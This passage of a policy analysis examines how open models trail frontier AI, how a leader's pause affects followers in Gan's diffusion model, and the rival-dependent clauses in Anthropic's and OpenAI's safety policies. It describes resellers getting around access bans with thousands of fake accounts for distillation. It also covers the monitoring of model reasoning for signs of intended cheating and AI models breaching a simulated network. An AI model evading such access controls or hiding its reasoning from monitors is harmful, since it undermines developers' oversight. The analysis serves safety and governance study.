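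Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks Delangue overstates the case. He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. He is right about the hospital, which may have to wait for a supplier's patch, test it on medical equipment and find a time to switch that equipment off. An open model shortens the part of D spent finding the flaw, which was already the quick part. Few hospitals employ people who can start using a new model in the middle of an attack, as Hugging Face does.

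Delangue's argument fits software suppliers better. A supplier that fixes a flaw protects every customer who installs the update, and open models can help both find the flaw and write the fix. Experts told Metz that they expected more attacks soon and better defences over time. That is plausible, but later improvements do little for a hospital attacked in the meantime.

### Software and biology

A software company can send a fix to millions of machines within days. Defending people against a new pathogen may mean developing a vaccine, testing it, manufacturing it and giving it to most of the population. If this takes three years, and the lag and early access stay at five and two months, the exposed time is 29 months. Doubling the lag only reduces it to 24. If Greenblatt's 100,000 expected deaths a year were right, those five months would still save about 42,000 lives in expectation.

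Alexander is less worried because so few bioterrorists succeed. But a median of zero deaths per attack is almost useless for estimating how deadly the worst attack would be, and Greenblatt's figure comes mostly from rare pandemics. The two views are compatible as descriptions of the past, but they differ on how likely it is that the first serious AI-assisted attack would be small enough to serve as a warning.

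Some biological defences could be put in place much faster than a vaccine. Companies that make DNA to order can check the sequence and the customer. Greenblatt thinks much better screening could remove most of the risk as long as models only help amateurs, but not once models help develop new weapons. He also guesses that removing virology from an open model's training data might cut the risk to a half or a third of what it would otherwise be. These measures depend more on rules and cooperation than on new science, so governments could shorten D considerably if they began at the first warning.

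It is unclear how much time is left after Adler's warning. By April 2026, 11 months after the release of Claude Opus 4, an open model had overtaken the closed models of mid-2025 in general capability, but how far open models lag in biology is unknown.

### When progress speeds up

The faster progress is, the more capability a constant lag is worth. If capability doubles every T months, the frontier is ahead by a factor of

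2^(L/T)

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that AI models can complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. If a developer is five months behind, frontier models can complete tasks 1.5 times as long as its models can at the slower rate, and 2.1 times as long at the faster one. If the doubling time fell to three months, the ratio would be 3.2.

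Within a few months, new AI models can consistently succeed at a cyberattack that earlier ones consistently failed. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardened simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, released only that summer, failed every time. The test had no human defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a router error made the attack easier than AISI had intended.

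Faster progress favours defenders who can use the best closed models, because their tools are further ahead of anything an attacker can download. This supports Alexander's argument about takeover, provided that the leading systems are safe. But faster progress favours attackers wherever defence moves at human speed. If a repair takes 12 months and open models stay a constant time behind the frontier, their hacking ability grows 2.8-fold during the repair at the slower rate and 5.9-fold at the faster one. Faster progress also leaves governments less time to act between a small disaster and a large one, which weakens Alexander's case for waiting to act on misuse.

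## What a frontier developer's restraint can achieve

When a frontier developer slows down, its followers have less to learn from, because they train on its outputs, read its papers and hire its staff. How much this delays them depends on how much of their progress is their own. Some argue that restraint is pointless because someone will build the dangerous system anyway, so a careful company that slows down merely gives up its lead to a careless one. That argument assumes that the leader's pace doesn't affect when followers build the system.

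### How a leader's pace affects a follower's

*Agreements Have a Clock* models a follower that advances by a + δG each month, where a is the progress from its own research, G is its gap to the leader, and δ is the fraction of that gap it closes by learning from the leader. Gan applies the model to two countries, but it could also describe two companies. The *calendar lag* is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, and the *catch-up time* is how long the leader would stay ahead if it stopped advancing today.

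Suppose the leader halts and the follower does no research of its own. The gap then shrinks as

G(t) = G₀ e^(−δt)

where G₀ is the gap when the leader halts. If δ is 0.1, the gap halves in about seven months (ln 2 / 0.1) and halves again in the next seven. The follower keeps getting closer but never catches up, because it has less to learn each month.

A follower that also does its own research catches up after

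T = ln(1 + δG₀/a) / δ

months. The table applies this to a follower that is six months behind and had been keeping pace with the leader until the leader halted for good. If the leader had carried on, the follower would have reached the two levels after 6 and 12 months.

| Share of the follower's progress learned from the leader | Time to reach the halted leader's level | Time to reach a level six months of progress beyond it |
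|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0 months | 12.0 months |
| 20% | 6.7 months | 14.2 months |
| 50% | 8.3 months | 20.3 months |
| 80% | 12.1 months | 42.1 months |

The halt delays the follower most at the higher level, because once the follower has overtaken the leader, it has nobody left to learn from. These times are probably overestimates for followers whose own research speeds up as they buy more chips.

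A leader can also slow down without stopping. If it slows by a tenth, the follower that gets 80% of its progress by learning from the leader eventually slows by a tenth too, and the gap between them shrinks only from 6 months of normal progress to 5.25. For the follower that gets 20% of its progress this way, the gap shrinks to 3 months before it settles. If the leader progresses more slowly than the follower would through its own research alone, the follower eventually overtakes the leader.

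So leaders partly set the followers' timetable. Restraint at the frontier slows both, but it slows followers less as their own research grows.

### What a pause achieves in Gan's model

When Gan lets research speed up as computing power grows and AI helps with the work, an assumed lag of six months and catch-up time of 12 months require a δ of 10.6% a month. The follower then initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader.

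A more self-reliant follower catches up much faster. If the lag is still six months but the follower gets only 41% of its progress from the leader, it catches up in 7.6 months. If it has as much computing power as the leader and learns nothing from it, it catches up in 4.4 months.

The next table gives the chance of catastrophe under the model. The follower races at full speed in every row except the last. A country finishes the race when its AI surpasses human scientists in every domain.

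| What happens | If the danger ends when one country finishes | If the danger lasts until both finish |
|---|---|---|
| The leader races too | 80% | 99% |
| The leader pauses for 12 months and gives all its computing to customers | 71% | 96% |
| The leader pauses for 12 months and puts the freed computing into safety research | 29% | 94% |
| The leader keeps its speed but takes computing from customers for safety research | 57% | 99% |
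| The leader slows down whenever its monthly risk would exceed a ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Both countries pause for 24 months and continue safety research | 7% | 79% |

Most of the benefit of a pause comes from the safety research the leader does during it. Timing also matters. The monthly ceiling makes things worse than an unrestrained race because it slows the leader late in development, when its systems are most dangerous, which gives the follower time to catch up with equally dangerous systems.

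In the second column, where the follower goes on to finish its own development with weaker precautions, a year's pause by the leader lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%. The risk would fall to 62% if the follower built up safety knowledge at the leader's normal rate, or to 47% if it adopted half of the leader's safety progress. Someone who expects the follower to remain dangerous should therefore care at least as much about whether the leader's safety methods spread as about whether the leader pauses.

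The paper's title refers to a problem with mutual pauses. The gap between the countries stays fixed, but both keep adding chips, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that secretly resumed development would catch up. The catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. The countries therefore need more intensive monitoring to deter cheating, and in Gan's example, after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than they gain from the agreement. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to 31.8 months, and doubling it prevents any agreement from starting. These dates are based on illustrative values, but the problem would affect any pause during which computing power kept growing.

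A single company can achieve less by pausing than Gan's leading country can. If OpenAI stopped and Anthropic or Google were two months behind, a follower that could learn equally well from any of them would lose about two months at most. The table's results for a pausing leader therefore apply only if all of a country's frontier developers pause together.

### Clauses that depend on rivals' conduct

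A leading developer may lower its own standards if it sees that a careless rival is close behind, and two frontier developers have written this possibility into their safety policies.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." The plans that don't depend on others include a promise to keep or improve its existing protections against helping people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons.

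An appendix sets out three commitments that depend on rivals. The two that could require a delay cover models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
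- If it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.
- If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

Neither commitment to delay applies when even one careless competitor is close behind, which is the situation that the claim about the least careful actor describes. If Anthropic had five competitors close behind, each with an independent 80% chance of having strong precautions, the chance that all five did would be 33%. A significant lead is also unlikely, since Anthropic and OpenAI passed the same score on Epoch AI's index on the same day in February 2026.

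In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause in any circumstances. In the July version, 3.4, the company says it would "strongly consider" pausing even where none of the three commitments applied. This is a statement of intent, which the company would have to act on when competition gave it the most to lose by pausing.

The July version contains a useful check. If Anthropic judges the industry's risk to be high but goes ahead mainly because other developers' systems already pose similar dangers, the decision needs approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic must also explain how its capabilities and precautions compare with its competitors'. These requirements make it harder for the company to lower its standard quietly, but they don't prevent it from doing so.

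OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has had a similar clause since April 2025. It lets OpenAI relax its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a model with a dangerous capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

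The last condition is good because two companies that both followed it could not keep undercutting each other, as each would have to stay above the other. A third company with no such rule could still pull both down to just above its own level. The condition about overall risk is weaker, for the same reason that judging releases one at a time by their marginal risk is weak.

OpenAI may change the clause. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework.

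### Whether the clauses are justified

Besides its collective action argument, Anthropic argues that a developer that paused alone would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also suggested that, without regulation, no company could slow down alone.

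*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by one of the people who pushed for the new policy, defends it. The post points out that earlier versions of the policy always warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. It also concedes that people could easily have thought Anthropic had made a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

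A critic in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong replied that if the commitment had always depended on other companies, the policy could have said so directly. The critic considered the change massive because the old commitment was worded as unconditional. This seems right about the promise, whether or not Anthropic had good reasons to drop it, because a rival or government that planned around the earlier commitment can't rely on the new one in the same way.

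Conditional promises have one advantage. If every leading developer promised to match the others' precautions once all of them had strong ones, none would have to fear that rivals would exploit its caution. But these promises would also let every developer wait for another to begin.

A leading developer can more easily justify lowering its standards for misuse than for loss of control, because a system it might lose control of is dangerous whatever its rivals do. Anthropic's two commitments to delay concern models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and loss of control is one of the main worries with such models. The policy is therefore least binding in a case where the leader's own caution matters most.

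### What a leader can do alone to slow diffusion

A leader that doesn't want to slow down can still try to make itself harder to learn from. In Gan's model, halving the diffusion rate, δ, lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. If the leader pauses for only 12 months, the chance of catastrophe falls from 29% to 25%, assuming the danger ends when one country finishes. If the leader uses the extra time for a longer pause with safety research, the chance falls to 18%, so slowing diffusion helps most when the leader also intends to slow down.

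Restricting access is the most direct measure. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, but resellers get around this with large networks of fake accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with ordinary customers' traffic. When Anthropic closed an account, another replaced it. In response, Anthropic improved its detection and tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, because fraudsters exploited these most.

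Those checks burden some of the people who do the most useful outside work. A student or an independent security researcher may have trouble proving who they are, while a well-funded company can pay a reseller for access. Restricting the model itself hinders defenders more, as Mythos Preview's release to selected organisations showed. Developers can also share technical signs of distillation with each other and with cloud companies, as Anthropic says it does. This hinders outside researchers little unless it leads companies to block them by mistake.

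A developer can hide its model's reasoning, which is what a small student model learned most from in the distillation experiments, at least on easy problems. Followers can partly work around this too. Anthropic says DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and that Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. The student would then learn from an explanation written after the answer, which might be less useful than the original reasoning.

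When a developer hides its model's reasoning, outside safety researchers lose important evidence. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model is easier to monitor if it writes down an intention to cheat while it reasons. An outsider who sees only the answer could miss that intention. A developer could show the full reasoning only to vetted testers, but it would then be choosing who could check its work.

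Publishing less slows the spread of training methods, and frontier developers already keep many of these to themselves. But they may also withhold safety methods that followers could use. In Gan's model, a follower that adopts half of the leader's safety progress greatly reduces the risk, even if it finishes its own development. A leader should therefore publish safety work and withhold methods that mainly make training cheaper. Some results, such as a better way to train a model to follow instructions, both improve safety and make training cheaper, so they don't fit cleanly into either group.

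Securing the weights is the form of restraint that burdens outsiders least, because they never had access to a closed model's weights. The developer's own staff bear most of the inconvenience. But Clymer and colleagues warned in 2025 that stopping the most capable attackers would take years of work and measures far beyond leading companies' existing practices.

In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders and employees working under a state's influence from the threats that its security standard had to withstand. It reasoned that few employees could steal the weights, so they added little to the risk of biological misuse compared with a jailbreak available to many users. That is reasonable for misuse by amateurs, but it leaves a gap in protection against rival states, which would need only one such employee to get the weights.

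These measures do little unless other leading developers take them too, as Z.ai's alleged switch to a less guarded American model suggests.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI provided the clearest test of restraint in 2026. Kanchwala's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that in August the company paused some frontier training after the attack on Hugging Face and after finding that its Astra system might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. Constantin adds that OpenAI's new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached that level and said the model needed stronger safeguards.

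By November OpenAI was holding back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, until it met the company's safety standards. The company also believed it should train frontier models without live internet access, and it required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage. OpenAI acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases. So at least one leading developer has accepted some delay without a law requiring it.

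The monitoring might also slow research. Gan assumes that quadrupling research computing only doubles the speed of progress. On that assumption, OpenAI's progress would be about 9% slower if the overhead applied to all its research and the company bought no extra chips to compensate. That is close to the earlier example of a leader that slows by a tenth, though OpenAI is only one of several leaders.

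OpenAI's pause has had no visible effect on followers so far. Z.ai, Moonshot and Tencent all released open models between August and November, but these releases are weak evidence either way, because the companies had probably done much of the training before the pause could have affected them.

Even a pause by the whole frontier would be hard to detect this soon. If the leader stops for one month, the follower that gets 80% of its progress from the leader ends that month only about two days behind where it would otherwise have been. Three months later it is 11 days behind, and after six months it is 18 days behind. It eventually loses nearly the whole month, but measured lags are too imprecise to reveal a delay of days.

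Holding back a finished model keeps outsiders from distilling it but, unlike a pause in training, lets the developer's own research continue, and AISI has already tested a GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic showed this kind of restraint with Mythos Preview. That may have delayed Z.ai, but there is no comparison to show whether it did, and Z.ai still nearly matched the model at writing exploits within five months.

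A leader's restraint can also affect what followers choose to publish. Moonshot aims not to extend the outer limit of hacking ability. If it judges that limit by the models people can already use, each powerful model a leader releases lets Moonshot publish a stronger model than it could before. Holding a model back leaves the limit where it was, but this restrains only followers that have adopted such a standard.
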